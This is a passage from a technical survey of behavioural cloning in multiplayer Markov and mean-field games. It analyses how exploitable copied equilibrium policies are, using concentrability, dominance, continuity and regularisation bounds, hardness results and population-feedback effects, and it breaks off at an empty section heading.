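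The square comes from the order of the steps in the proof, and a different order removes it. The original proof averages the error over the experts' states first and multiplies by the coefficient afterwards. Instead, insert the error for each state, √(|A|/(N·d(s))), directly into the sum over the deviation's states:

Σₛ d′(s) e(s) ≲ √(|A|/N) · Σₛ d′(s)/√d(s) ≤ √(C|A|/N) · Σₛ √d′(s) ≤ √(C|S||A|/N).

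The middle step uses d′/√d = √d′ · √(d′/d), where the last factor is at most √C. The Nash gap now grows with √C, and the number of recordings needed grows with C. A state that is C times rarer in the data appears in 1/C as many recordings, which makes its error √C times larger, not C times. With this change, the upper bound for cloning also matches the lower bound in its dependence on coverage. The bounds still differ because only the upper one includes factors for states, actions and horizon.

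Even with perfect coverage, a copy in a game can need far more data than a copy that acts alone. Rajaraman and colleagues' single-agent bound on the loss falls as 1/N, because random errors in the observed frequencies cancel on average. A best responder prevents this cancellation by adapting to the particular copy it faces. In ordinary matching pennies, N recordings leave a copy with a typical bias of 0.5/√N towards heads or tails, and a best responder wins an average of twice that bias per round. Reducing the copy's loss to 0.01 per round takes about 10,000 recordings, even though the game has only one state and two actions.

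### When states resemble one another

The bounds so far treat every state as unrelated to every other, so each needs its own recordings. Viano and colleagues instead require the recordings to cover features. In their linear Markov games, each pair of a state and a player's action is described by d known features, the numbers φ(s, a). They assume that when the other players follow the experts, the player's expected reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these numbers.

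Suppose player 1 deviates and the designer wants to bound the error of player 2's copy at the next step. The expected error after player 1 takes action a in state s is also a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·w for some list of weights w. Let v be the average feature vector that the deviation produces, and let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the recorded play of the experts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

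v·w ≤ √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v) · √(wᵀΛw).

The first factor is small if the deviation's features point in directions in which the recorded features vary a lot. Its largest value over steps, players and best responses is the feature-level concentrability coefficient C_φ. The second factor is at most the root-mean-square error on the experts' data.

For example, suppose there are two features, and the recorded moves have features (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Then both diagonal entries of Λ are ½. A deviation with features (0.6, 0.4) gives C_φ = √(2 · 0.36 + 2 · 0.16) ≈ 1.02, although no recording contains that move. Its consequences are a 60–40 mixture of those of the recorded moves. If all the recorded moves had features (1, 0), the data would contain nothing about the second feature and C_φ would be infinite.

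Viano and colleagues proved that cloning then needs on the order of H⁵C_φ²d/G² recordings, up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. The number of states does not appear in this bound, and a rare state no longer needs many recordings of its own, because the copy fits one weight per feature instead of one table entry per state. If every state-action pair has its own feature, C_φ is the square root of a visiting ratio, so C_φ² is the ratio itself, which also appears to the first power in the improved bound above.

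Guesses based on overlapping features work in unseen states that are missing from the data only because they are rare. They do not work in states that the experts would never reach, because of the linearity assumption. If the data cover the features of a deviating move, those features are a weighted sum of the features of recorded moves, and the move's next-state probabilities are the same weighted sum of the recorded moves' next-state probabilities. A state that has probability 0 after every recorded move therefore also has probability 0 after the deviation. In the three-state game, b₂ leads to s₃, which no recorded move reaches, so any features that satisfy the assumption give b₂ an infinite coefficient.

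Features can also be too coarse. If φ(s, a) is the same constant for every state and action, C_φ equals 1, its smallest possible value, and coverage looks perfect. But the linearity assumption then holds only if the next state has the same distribution whatever the players do. The theorem also requires that the features can express the experts' policy, and constant features give every action the same score, so the copy can only play uniformly at random.

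A milder case is a copy of player 1 that treats s₂ and s₃ as the same state. The expert plays a₁ 60% of the time in s₂, where the choice makes no difference, so the copy also plays a₁ 60% of the time in s₃. With the simplified payoffs, it loses 0.28 on average in s₃. This is less than the 0.4 it loses by guessing evenly, but only by luck, because the expert could equally well have played a₁ 10% of the time in s₂. Features that merge the two states violate the assumption because the states have different rewards.

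Good features distinguish two states if and only if their rewards, transitions or expert behaviour differ. Finding such features requires knowledge of the game. Viano and colleagues tested three sets of features in a small grid game, and cloning removed the Nash gap with only one of them.

### Checking coverage in advance

A designer would like to know the coefficient C_max before relying on a cloned policy. But it depends on best responses, which depend on rewards the learner does not have, and on what the experts would do in states they may never have visited. Freihaut and colleagues note that C_max is hard to calculate even in simple grid games where everything is known.

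The same difficulty arises in solving games from fixed datasets, where the data include rewards and the learner has to calculate an equilibrium instead of copying one. Cui and Du (2022), in *When Are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, showed that data covering only the equilibrium are not enough. They require unilateral coverage, which means that the data include everything that can happen when one player deviates in any way from the equilibrium and the others keep to it.

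Cui and Du's condition is stricter than C_max in two ways. It includes all deviations, not only best responses, and it covers actions as well as states, because the learner has to find out the payoff of each deviation. Freihaut and colleagues point out that Cui and Du's impossibility proof does not apply to imitation. The proof compares two one-shot games that differ in the payoff of one unrecorded joint action and so have different equilibria. A learner that has to calculate the equilibrium cannot tell which game it is in, but a learner with recordings of the equilibrium can copy it without knowing.

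Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because one must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient for finding it. They instead require coverage of single-player deviations from a known reference policy, which is easier to check. However, their method penalizes players for straying from the reference policy, so it finds an equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original game.

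A designer with an accurate simulator can partly check coverage for cloning without knowing the rewards. From each recorded state, the designer lets each player in turn try every action while the others choose actions recorded there, and checks whether every resulting state is also in the recordings. If so, no single player can leave the recorded states by deviating, whether against the experts or the copies, and the coefficient is finite, though it may be large. If some action leads outside the recorded states, as b₂ does in the three-state game, the copy has no recorded action to imitate there. The check cannot show whether a wrong action there would be harmful, because that depends on the rewards.

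## Games in which a small cloning error guarantees small exploitability

The concentrability coefficient can be infinite, and even when it is finite, a designer usually cannot calculate it. Bergerault and colleagues looked for bounds on the Nash gap that avoid both problems. They want a bound to be consistent, meaning that it falls to zero with the imitation error, and tractable, meaning that a computer can evaluate it from what the designer assumes about the game in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size). With such a bound, a designer could track exploitability during training from the cloning error alone.

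The value gap is always at most nε/(1−γ)². No similar bound on the Nash gap holds in every game, because of off-path states, so a guarantee has to assume something about the game. As before, rewards lie between −1 and 1, ε is an average L1 distance, and the Nash gap is the most that any one player can gain by deviating.

### Dominant strategies

A policy is dominant for a player if it earns that player at least as much as any alternative, whatever policies the others follow. If every expert's policy is dominant, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

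Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1−γ)².

In any equilibrium, player i's expert policy πᵢ is a best response to the other experts. With dominance it is also a best response to their copies, however badly those behave. The most player i can gain by deviating from the copies is therefore what it would gain by going back to πᵢ, which is Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂). Adding and subtracting the experts' value Vᵢ(π) gives

[ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ] + [ Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π̂) ].

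The second bracket is player i's value gap, which is at most nε/(1−γ)². In the first bracket, player i follows the expert policy in both terms and only the other n−1 players differ, so the same argument bounds it by (n−1)ε/(1−γ)². The two bounds add up to (2n−1)ε/(1−γ)², which Bergerault and colleagues round up.

Each bracket compares some joint policy with the experts' play, so the performance difference lemma can average the errors over the states the experts visit, where cloning keeps the errors small. In the three-state game, this proof fails at the first step because b₁ is player 2's best choice only while player 1 threatens to play a₁ in s₃. Dominance rules out equilibria that depend on such a threat.

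With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 4, and the largest possible gap is 200. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires an ε of 0.000025, which for an expert who never randomises means one wrong action in 80,000 steps. According to Bergerault and colleagues, tens of thousands of examples can reduce the error to about 0.01 in small tabular games. At that error the bound is 400, twice the largest possible gap. With γ = 0.8, the same error gives a bound of 1, and the largest possible gap is 10, so the guarantee is mainly useful for short games.

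### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the textbook example of a game with a dominant strategy. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table shows what a player earns per round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.2 |

Defecting earns more in a single round, whatever the partner does. If the players repeat the game with γ = 0.99 but their policies cannot depend on earlier rounds, nothing a player does now can affect what the partner does later, so always defecting is dominant.

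Suppose both experts always defect, and each copy cooperates by mistake 1% of the time, so ε = 0.02. A player who switches to constant defection gains 0.2 in total, while the bound is 800. The bound is loose partly because it allows for mistakes that ruin the rest of the episode, which cannot happen in a game with one state.

Now let the state record both players' moves in the previous round, so that policies can react to them. One such policy is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Against tit for tat, always defecting earns 20.8 and always cooperating earns 60, so defection is no longer dominant. It is still an equilibrium, because nothing beats defecting against a partner who always defects. (People need not play it: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions an early repeated version in which sophisticated subjects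 did not.)

Without dominance, the guarantee fails. If two experts always defect, their recordings contain only the first round and rounds that follow mutual defection. The copies match the experts in those rounds, so ε = 0, but after any other outcome they choose each action with probability 1/2. Player 1 can exploit the copy of player 2 by cooperating in the first round and after every mutual defection, and defecting otherwise. Player 1 gives up 0.2 each time it cooperates, but the copy then cooperates with probability 1/2 in the next round. Player 1 earns about 0.4 per round instead of 0.2, and gains 19.7 in total.

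The designer could prevent this by hiding the previous round from the copies, which would then always defect. But hiding it would be harmful if the experts always cooperated because each would punish a defection. The copies would then cooperate unconditionally, and a player who always defected against them would gain 0.4 per round, or 40 in total. Whether it is safe to ignore past moves depends on the equilibrium, and the designer cannot learn this from the recordings alone.

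### Best responses that move only a little

Dominance means that a player's best response stays the same when the others change their policies. Bergerault and colleagues relax this to the condition that it changes only by a limited amount. Suppose the other players' joint policy is within ε of their experts'. If player i's best response is then always within δ(ε) of player i's expert policy, the game is δ-continuous at that equilibrium. Both distances are L1 averages over the states the experts visit, so δ lies between 0 and 2. The general bound is

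Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε))/(1−γ)².

The proof is the same as the one above, except that the best response replaces πᵢ in the first bracket, which adds δ(ε) to the error. With more than two players, the other players' errors add up, so δ should be evaluated at (n−1)ε. The bound is consistent if δ goes to zero as ε does, and tractable if δ is easy to calculate.

An average over the experts' states can detect a deviation to states they never visit, because a player acting alone can only reach such a state by taking, in some visited state, an action that the expert never takes there. In the three-state game, the best response to a copy that guesses in s₃ is to play b₂ in s₁, where expert player 2 always plays b₁. The distance between the best response and the expert's policy in s₁ is therefore 2, the maximum, and s₁, unlike s₃, has weight in the average. Conversely, if δ(0) = 0, it doesn't matter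 what exact copies do off the path, because no best response goes there.

For this reason the bound can stay finite when a best response reaches unvisited states, whereas the concentrability bound of Freihaut and colleagues is then infinite. A finite bound can still be useless, though. The states at step t carry a total weight of (1−γ)γᵗ. If the best response is certain to leave the experts' path at that step, δ is at least 2(1−γ)γᵗ and the bound is at least

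2γᵗ/(1−γ),

which is the most that a player could possibly gain from step t onwards. With γ = 0.99 this is 200 for a departure at the very start, the trivial maximum, and 27 for one after 200 steps. The bound therefore only helps if profitable deviations leave the path late or with low probability.

The definition also has a technical flaw. When there are several best responses, Bergerault and colleagues measure the distance from the expert to the furthest one. In the three-state game, player 1's choices in s₁ and s₂ have no effect, so some best responses differ from the expert in both states, which makes δ(0) needlessly large. The proof works equally well with the closest best response, because all best responses earn the same. With that change, a weakly dominant policy always has δ = 0, as they intend.

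The difficulty is more serious when players randomise in equilibrium. In matching pennies, an expert shows heads half the time. If the opponent's copy leans even slightly towards heads, the only best response is to always choose the same side, which is at distance 1 from the expert's even mix. So δ(ε) = 1 for every positive ε, although the Nash gap shrinks in proportion to ε. For the copies that show heads 55% of the time, ε is 0.1 and the Nash gap for one round is 0.11, but the δ bound is 1.4. For the same copies, the concentrability bound on the sum of the two players' gains is 0.2, which is exactly the true sum. Each bound can therefore be informative in a game where the other is not.

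### A rare state that reverses the best response

When the experts visit every state, exact matching is safe, but a small error is not necessarily nearly safe. Bergerault and colleagues built a chain game to show this.

In a simple version of it, player 1 chooses at each step to wait or jump. Waiting moves the game one state along a chain, and jumping moves it straight to the last state, where it stays. Rewards occur only in the last state and depend only on player 2's action there. One action gives player 2 a reward of 1 per step and player 1 a reward of −1. The other gives player 2 nothing and player 1 a reward of 1.

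Expert player 2 always chooses the first action, so expert player 1 waits to delay reaching the last state. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the chain is long enough that the experts reach the last state after 760 steps. They visit every state, but the last one has a weight of only about 0.0005. If a copy of player 2 takes the wrong action there and is perfect everywhere else, its cloning error is about 0.001. Against this copy, player 1's best response is to jump immediately, for a gain of 99.

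Jumping in every state is also a best response. It differs from the expert's waiting as much as two policies can, so δ = 2 by the original definition. Even the closest best response, which jumps only from the first state, raises the bound to the trivial value of 200. The concentrability coefficient is also large, because player 1 can visit the last state about 2,000 times as often as the experts do.

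In this game, a smaller error would be safe, because Player 1 profits from jumping only if the copy takes the wrong action more than half the time, which requires an ε above 0.0005. But doubling the length of the chain lowers that threshold to about 0.0000002 and leaves the gain at 99. No positive ε is small enough to be safe in all such games. Bergerault and colleagues conclude that for the class of games in which exact copies are safe, the only valid δ is the trivial one, which equals 2 for every positive ε.

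### Rewarding players for randomness

Sudden reversals happen because a best responder puts all its probability on the best action, even if that action is only slightly better than the others. Bergerault and colleagues argue that standard regularisation techniques make these reversals less abrupt. The most common technique, entropy regularisation, gives each player a bonus equal to the entropy of its action probabilities multiplied by a temperature τ. Entropy measures randomness, from 0 for a certain choice to log |A| for a uniform choice among |A| actions. A player who maximises reward plus bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value. When all players do this, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, note that this equilibrium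 is unique in two-player zero-sum matrix games, where each player acts once.

In matching pennies, the regularised equilibrium is still an even mix. If the opponent's copy is off by ε, playing one side of the coin earns ε on average and playing the other earns −ε, which gives δ(ε) = tanh(ε/τ). For small errors this is roughly ε/τ, so δ now rises gradually from zero instead of jumping.

| Opponent's error ε | δ without regularisation | δ at τ = 0.1 | δ at τ = 1 |
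|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Regularisation also gives every action a positive probability. Experts who play this way sometimes make the moves that a deviating player would make, so enough recordings would include the states those moves lead to. At low temperatures, this could require an impractical number of recordings. An action worth 0.2 less than the best one is about a seventh as likely as the best one when τ = 0.1, and two billionths as likely when τ = 0.01.

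However, regularisation changes the game by rewarding players for being unpredictable. The smooth δ applies to opponents who also value randomness. An opponent who only wants to win still gains 0.1 per round against a copy with an error of 0.1, whatever temperature is used in the analysis.

If the temperature is low enough, the two games are close. Cen and colleagues show that in a zero-sum matrix game, setting

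τ = G / (4(log |A| + log |B|)),

where |A| and |B| are the players' numbers of actions, and solving the regularised game accurately enough gives a Nash gap of at most G (in the sum form) in the original game. For zero-sum Markov games, *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) likewise bounds the distance between the original and regularised equilibria by the regularisation weight. But low temperatures bring back the steepness. In matching pennies, a tolerance of G = 0.1 requires τ = 0.018, and an error of 0.01 then gives δ = 0.50, only half the jump without regularisation.

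The case for regularisation is stronger if the experts play a quantal response equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that researchers use these equilibria to model people, who do not always pick the best action. But such experts are not at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so even a perfect copy is as exploitable as they are.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the effect of temperature in a two-player game of tag on a six-square grid. One player chases the other, and they swap roles when they collide. The tagger receives a constant penalty, so each player wants to avoid the role. They computed the regularised equilibrium with γ = 0.8, then made a range of imperfect copies by adding random noise to it in every state, rather than by training on recordings. For each copy, they estimated the cloning error from 2,000 episodes and calculated the best response.

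In the first experiment, with 400 noise levels and a temperature of 0.1, δ and the Nash gap both tended to rise with the cloning error, and the general bound held. The bound was easy to satisfy because, with an effective horizon of 5, it is at least 25 times δ and exceeds the largest possible gap of 10 once δ passes 0.4. In the second experiment, with 250 copies, higher temperatures tended to give a lower δ, both over a wide range of cloning errors and for errors near 0.01. Bergerault and colleagues caution that a lower δ does not necessarily mean a lower Nash gap.

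Their estimate of δ is also likely to be too low, because it is the largest distance found among the sampled copies, while the definition covers every possible copy with the same error. Random noise spread over all states rarely produces a copy like the one in the chain game, whose error is all in the state where it does the most damage. The experiments therefore suggest that regularisation smooths typical best responses, but they do not establish a value of δ that a designer could use in the bound. Bergerault and colleagues also suggest that risk aversion might smooth best responses, but they did not test this.

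### The smallest gap an error allows

An upper bound limits how exploitable a copy with a given error can be. Bergerault and colleagues also studied the lowest exploitability such a copy can have. For a given game, this is the smallest Nash gap among all joint policies whose state-action occupancy differs from some equilibrium's by exactly that error. If this minimum were well above zero, the designer would know that no copy with that error could be safe. They prove that calculating it is PPAD-hard, even for bimatrix games, in which two players each act once and the designer knows both payoff tables.

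PPAD is a class of search problems that are certain to have a solution. Its defining problem concerns a network of one-way links in which every node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. There must be one, but the network can be exponentially larger than the short program that describes it, so following the line may take far too long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

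The proof uses a fast method for computing the smallest gap to find an equilibrium. It lowers the payoffs of one action below every other payoff in the table and recomputes the smallest gap. If the gap rises, the equilibrium being sought uses that action. Repeating this for every action identifies all the actions the equilibrium uses. A linear program then finds their probabilities, because a player who mixes several actions must earn the same from each.

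This result concerns exact calculation for arbitrary games, so it does not rule out fast methods for special classes. The proof does not cover two-player zero-sum games, for example, where linear programming finds equilibria quickly. The result also does not rule out easily computed upper bounds, such as the one for dominant strategies, or formulas for the smallest gap that are slow to evaluate.

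A designer who knows the rewards and transitions can still measure the exploitability of one particular copy. Calculating each player's best response to the other copies gives the exact Nash gap in polynomial time, without assuming anything about dominance, continuity or coverage. The usual obstacle in imitation learning is that the designer does not have the rewards.

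## Imitation in very large populations

Calculating a best response to every other player becomes impractical when a game has millions of players, such as the drivers in a city. A mean-field game treats the population as a continuum of identical players, so each player responds only to the population's distribution m, where m(s) is the share of players in state s. Rewards r(s, a, m) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, m) can both depend on m.

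In a continuum, a single player has no weight, so one who deviates alone leaves the population distribution m unchanged and cannot push the others into the off-path states that caused the worst losses in small games. But if a designer gives everyone the same copied policy, all the players make the same small errors at once and m shifts. Each player then faces an environment that differs from the recorded one, even in states where its own copy is accurate.

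Ramponi and colleagues bounded the exploitability of a population that clones experts playing a Nash equilibrium over H steps. Exploitability is the most that one player can gain by deviating from the population's policy. To get the cloning error ε, they average an L1 distance over the experts' states at each step and take the largest of these averages. Rewards in the experts' population lie between −r_max and r_max.

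### How a small error moves the crowd

The bounds depend on how strongly the population distribution m affects a player's transitions and rewards. If m changes by x in L1 distance, the player's next-state probabilities change by at most L_P·x in total and its rewards by at most L_r·x. With L_P = 0.1, moving 10% of the population from one state to another changes m by 0.2, so the next-state probabilities change by at most 0.02 in total.

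Let dₜ be the L1 distance at step t between a population of copies and a population of experts. Three things contribute to the distance at the next step:

- The copies start the step from a different distribution, which contributes at most dₜ.
- They choose different actions, which contributes at most ε.
- The transitions respond to the changed crowd, which contributes at most L_P·dₜ.

Adding these gives

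dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L_P)·dₜ + ε.

Both populations start from the same distribution, so d₀ = 0 and

dₜ ≤ ε · ((1 + L_P)ᵗ − 1)/L_P.

If the population affects only rewards, L_P is zero and the recursion gives dₜ ≤ tε, which is the ordinary drift of a single agent. A crowded beach is an example, if crowding makes the beach less pleasant but does not stop anyone from getting there. For this case, Ramponi and colleagues prove that

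exploitability ≤ (r_max + 2L_r)·H²ε,

which grows with H² like the single-agent bound.

In a traffic jam, the crowd also determines how far each driver gets, so L_P is positive. Each step then multiplies the existing shift by 1 + L_P. At L_P = 0.1 the factor is about 117 after 50 steps and 13,800 after 100. The bound becomes

exploitability ≤ [ r_max·H² + 2(L_r + r_max)(1 + L_P)ᴴ/L_P² ]·ε.

With r_max = 1, L_r = 0 and 100 steps, exploitability can never exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00007. Without the feedback, an ε below 0.02 would be enough. Ramponi and colleagues also give a version for the Kullback–Leibler divergence κ, in which √(2κ) replaces ε and the required accuracy is even harder to reach.

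Neither bound contains a concentrability coefficient. To see why, write V(π′, m) for what a single player earns with policy π′ in population m, and split the gain from a deviation π′ as before:

V(π′, m̂) − V(π̂, m̂) = [ V(π′, m̂) − V(π′, m) ] + [ V(π′, m) − V(π, m) ] + [ V(π, m) − V(π̂, m̂) ].

Here π and m belong to the experts, and π̂ and m̂ to the copies. The middle bracket is again never positive. The first bracket compares the same deviating player in two crowds, so it is small whenever the crowds are close, whatever states that player visits. For a fixed horizon, exploitability therefore goes to zero as ε does. No bound based only on cloning error and horizon can guarantee this in every small game.

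### Training one copy among experts

Adversarial imitation in a mean-field game usually places a single learner in a population of experts and trains it until its state-action distribution matches theirs. Since the population is fixed, this is ordinary single-agent imitation. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) describes a method of this kind that trains the policy against an estimate of the experts' population.

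Ramponi and colleagues measure the error of this approach as the largest L1 distance, at any step, between the state-action distributions of the lone copy and the experts. Exploitability is then at most

[ r_max·H + 2(L_r + r_max)(1 + L_P)ᴴ/L_P ]

times that error. The growth is still exponential because the error describes one copy among experts, while exploitability depends on what happens when everyone uses the copy. Ramponi and colleagues also object that the approach is circular, because the learner needs the experts' population in order to train but usually has only an estimate of it from samples.

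### Matching the crowd that the copies create

The alternative that Ramponi and colleagues propose compares a population made up entirely of copies with a population made up entirely of experts. The error is again the largest L1 distance between state-action distributions at any step, but now each policy drives its own population. Exploitability is at most

[ (2L_r + r_max)·H + 3L_P·r_max·H² ]

times this error. The recursion for dₜ is no longer necessary, because the error limits dₜ directly. A deviating player's own state distribution still differs between the two crowds, but the difference grows by at most L_P·dₜ per step. It therefore grows linearly, and adding it up over the episode gives H².

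The table shows how many times larger than the error the bound is, for L_P = 0.1, r_max = 1 and L_r = 0.

| What the error compares | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities in the experts' states | 26,000 | 2.8 million |
| One copy among experts, with the experts | 2,400 | 280,000 |
| A population of copies, with the experts | 800 | 3,100 |

A copy with a tiny cloning error can still produce a very different population, so a small error of the last kind is much harder to achieve. The rows therefore do not rank the methods at equal effort.

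It also requires a different training algorithm. Single-agent adversarial imitation improves the policy by reinforcement learning on a learned reward. Reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays the same when the policy changes. Here the population changes with the policy, so the learner must find the policy that yields the highest reward when everyone adopts it. This is a mean-field control problem, in which a planner chooses one policy for the whole population.

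The planner's solution usually differs from an equilibrium. For example, a planner might divide traffic between two roads to minimise the average journey time, even though some drivers would save time by switching. According to Ramponi and colleagues, the earliest work on imitation in mean-field games implicitly assumed that the experts had solved the planner's problem. They propose using mean-field control only as a step within training, with the experts still at an equilibrium.

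This approach needs a game or simulator in which the whole population can run the learner's policy, but it does not need a population of experts to interact with. The theory also has a gap. The single-agent method assumes that one can search for the reward and the policy in either order, which is true if the set of achievable distributions is convex. When transitions depend on the population, the set may not be convex, because a mixture of two achievable distributions may not be achievable by any policy. Ramponi and colleagues left the design of a practical algorithm to future work.

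### Whether the exponential growth is real

Ramponi and colleagues knew of no lower bound to match their exponential upper bounds. They tested the bounds on a game with two states. Everyone starts in a good state, which gives a reward of 0 per step. The bad state gives −1 per step, and nobody can leave it. In the good state, one action always leads to the bad state. The other, safer action leads there with probability L times the share of the population already in the bad state, capped at 1. The experts always choose the safer action, so none ever enters the bad state.

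Suppose each copy chooses the wrong action with probability p, which makes ε equal to 2p. While the share x of copies in the bad state is small, it follows

xₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 + L)·xₜ + p.

This is the recursion from the proof with L_P = L, where the L1 distance between the populations is 2x and ε is 2p. The crowd can therefore drift as fast as the proof allows.

Ramponi and colleagues calculated the errors and the resulting gap exactly, without training any policies, for L between 0.01 and 0.5 and horizons of up to 100 steps. As L increased, the ratio of the gap to the error grew exponentially with the horizon for cloning and for one copy among experts, but not for a population of copies.

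However, the quantity they plot as exploitability is actually the value gap. It adds up the share of copies in the bad state, which is what each player loses when copies replace all the experts. A player who deviates by always choosing the safer action still lives among the copies, and the crowd can still drag it into the bad state. Its only advantage is that it never makes the mistake itself, which is worth at most pH(H−1)/2. With L = 0.1 and one mistake per million actions, the two quantities are:

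| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per player when everyone uses the copy | 0.011 | 1.3 |
| Most that one player can gain by deviating | 0.0012 | 0.005 |

Doubling the horizon multiplies the loss by more than 100 but only quadruples the gain.

Exploitability also grows exponentially if we add a third action to the good state, with the same transitions as the safer action and a reward equal to the share of the population in the bad state. Among experts this action gives no reward, so always choosing the safer action is still an equilibrium. Among copies, a deviating player who uses it gains about 0.012 over 50 steps and 1.2 over 100. The theorem's bound for this game at 100 steps is 8.3, about seven times the actual gain. Any bound that depends only on ε, H and the two response constants must therefore grow exponentially, as the theorem's does.

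The example is about how much damage a given error can do. It says little about how many recordings a learner needs, because the experts always take the same action, which a learner that stores its policy as a table would pick up from one recording. The growth stops once nearly the whole population has moved.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, studied what happens when a finite number of players, N, use the exact equilibrium policy of a mean-field game. Random variation makes their distribution differ from the predicted one by about 1/√N. In the game they constructed, half the players should be on each side, but the transitions magnify any imbalance about fivefold every two steps. With a million players, an initial imbalance of about 0.001 grows to the size of the population in about nine steps. Exploitability is then of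 order H unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ. This shows that population feedback can make even a perfect copy of a mean-field equilibrium policy exploitable in a finite population, but it is not a lower bound for cloning, because the initial disturbance comes from chance rather than imitation.

In many games, the shift will grow more slowly. The 1 in 1 + L_P means that the whole existing shift carries into the next step, as happens when nobody can leave a state. Yardim and colleagues use a finer bound, which replaces the 1 with a measure of how much a player's next state depends on its current state and action. If this measure is 0.8 and L_P is 0.1, each step multiplies the existing shift by at most 0.9, and the total shift never exceeds 10ε. The loss can grow exponentially only if past errors persist in the population and the transitions amplify them.

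### Shocks that affect everyone

So far the population's path has been predictable, because individual randomness averages out in a continuum. Some random events affect everyone at once, such as weather that changes the output of every solar farm in a region. Economists call these events common noise. They make the population's distribution random, so a good policy has to respond to that distribution as well as to the player's own state.

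*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends the theory to policies that respond to the population. A constant L_E limits how strongly any policy, including a deviating player's, can respond to a change in the population, so the paper's bounds do not cover an opponent who reacts more sharply.

Their results for exploitability use two errors, both averaged over the common noise and then maximised over the steps:

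- The cloning error is the L1 distance between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, over the states and population distributions that occur when everyone is an expert. The bound contains (1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ.
- The adversarial error is the L1 distance between the state-action distributions of a population of copies and a population of experts under the same shocks. The bound grows with H².

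The adversarial result therefore corresponds to the alternative Ramponi and colleagues proposed, not to training one copy among experts. In the cloning result, the copies' reactions to the population add to the feedback. If L_P and L_E are both 0.1, the factor after 50 steps is about 9,100, compared with 117 when policies ignore the population.

Lambrecht and Laurière also show that when everyone else is an expert, the reward of a single cloned agent differs from an expert's by at most r_max·H² times the cloning error, however abruptly rewards or transitions respond to the population. The single-agent argument applies because the population is the same whether that one agent is a clone or an expert. A bound using their adversarial error also grows with H², but it requires limits on how strongly transitions and policies respond to the population. A company testing one cloned trader in an existing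 market could therefore see nearly expert performance and still face a large loss if every trader adopted the policy.

Lambrecht and Laurière's experiments use three games to compare copied policies that use the population's distribution with copied policies that use only the player's own state. In the first game, there are two states, and players prefer the less crowded one. In the second, people on a beach with 20 positions want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and the bar becomes less appealing when more than 10% of them are there. In the third, there are two nightclubs, and players like company. The experiments cover 25 combinations of parameters for each game, with five runs of each combination.

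Copies that could see the population did better in every setting, although in the nightclub game it was less clear that they earned more reward when playing among experts. The other copies learned only the expert's average behaviour. For example, they went towards the bar equally often whether it was empty or full. More recordings would not fix this, because the expert's choice depends on the population, which these copies cannot see.

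These experiments do not vary the horizon within a game, so they do not test the exponential bound. Lambrecht and Laurière trained both kinds of copy to match the experts' actions in the experts' own population, and used the adversarial error only to evaluate them. Neither paper tests whether training on that error would make a population of copies less exploitable.

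## Asking the expert about situations the data never reached

In the three-state game, no recording shows what the expert does in s₃. A learner that can query the expert can find out by playing b₂ itself. One such episode is enough to copy the expert's answer, and player 2 then no longer gains by going to s₃.

Interactive methods apply this idea to larger games. One player deviates, and the learner records what the other player's expert does in the resulting states and trains a copy of that expert on those records. The players then swap roles. Choosing the deviations is hard because there are far too many to try them all.

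As before, G is the Nash gap the designer will accept. This gap is called ε in the papers, but here ε is still the cloning error. S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any player has, and H is the horizon or effective horizon.

### Why the concentrability coefficient disappears

The important errors in player 2's copy are those in states reached when player 1 plays a best response to the copy while the expert plays for player 2. The concentrability coefficient arose from estimating these errors using games between two experts. A learner that can query the expert can choose which states its data come from.

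The learner can't choose which situations to ask the expert about by calculating the best response, because that depends on unknown rewards. But the imitation error only has to be small in games where the expert plays for player 2. In those games, player 1 faces an ordinary Markov decision process that doesn't depend on the copy. If the data cover everything player 1 can reach in that process, they also cover every best response.

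Suppose that for each state s and step h, the learner has found a way for player 1 to reach s at step h with at least half the highest possible probability. With S states and H steps, there are SH such targets. If the learner picks one at random before each episode, no deviation can reach a state at a given step more than 2SH times as often as it appears in the data. This bound replaces the concentrability coefficient and is finite in every game. With 72 states and 10 steps, it is 1,440. The learner can ignore states that no deviation reaches with more than a tiny probability, because an opponent can't get there often enough to gain much.

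The current copy can play the game while the expert only gives the action it would have taken, as in DAgger. The performance difference lemma still applies with the expert and the copy swapped, but the relevant states are now those that arise in play against the copy. These states change whenever the copy does, so the learner has to keep collecting data in rounds. The earlier algorithms all work this way.

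### Trying every deviation

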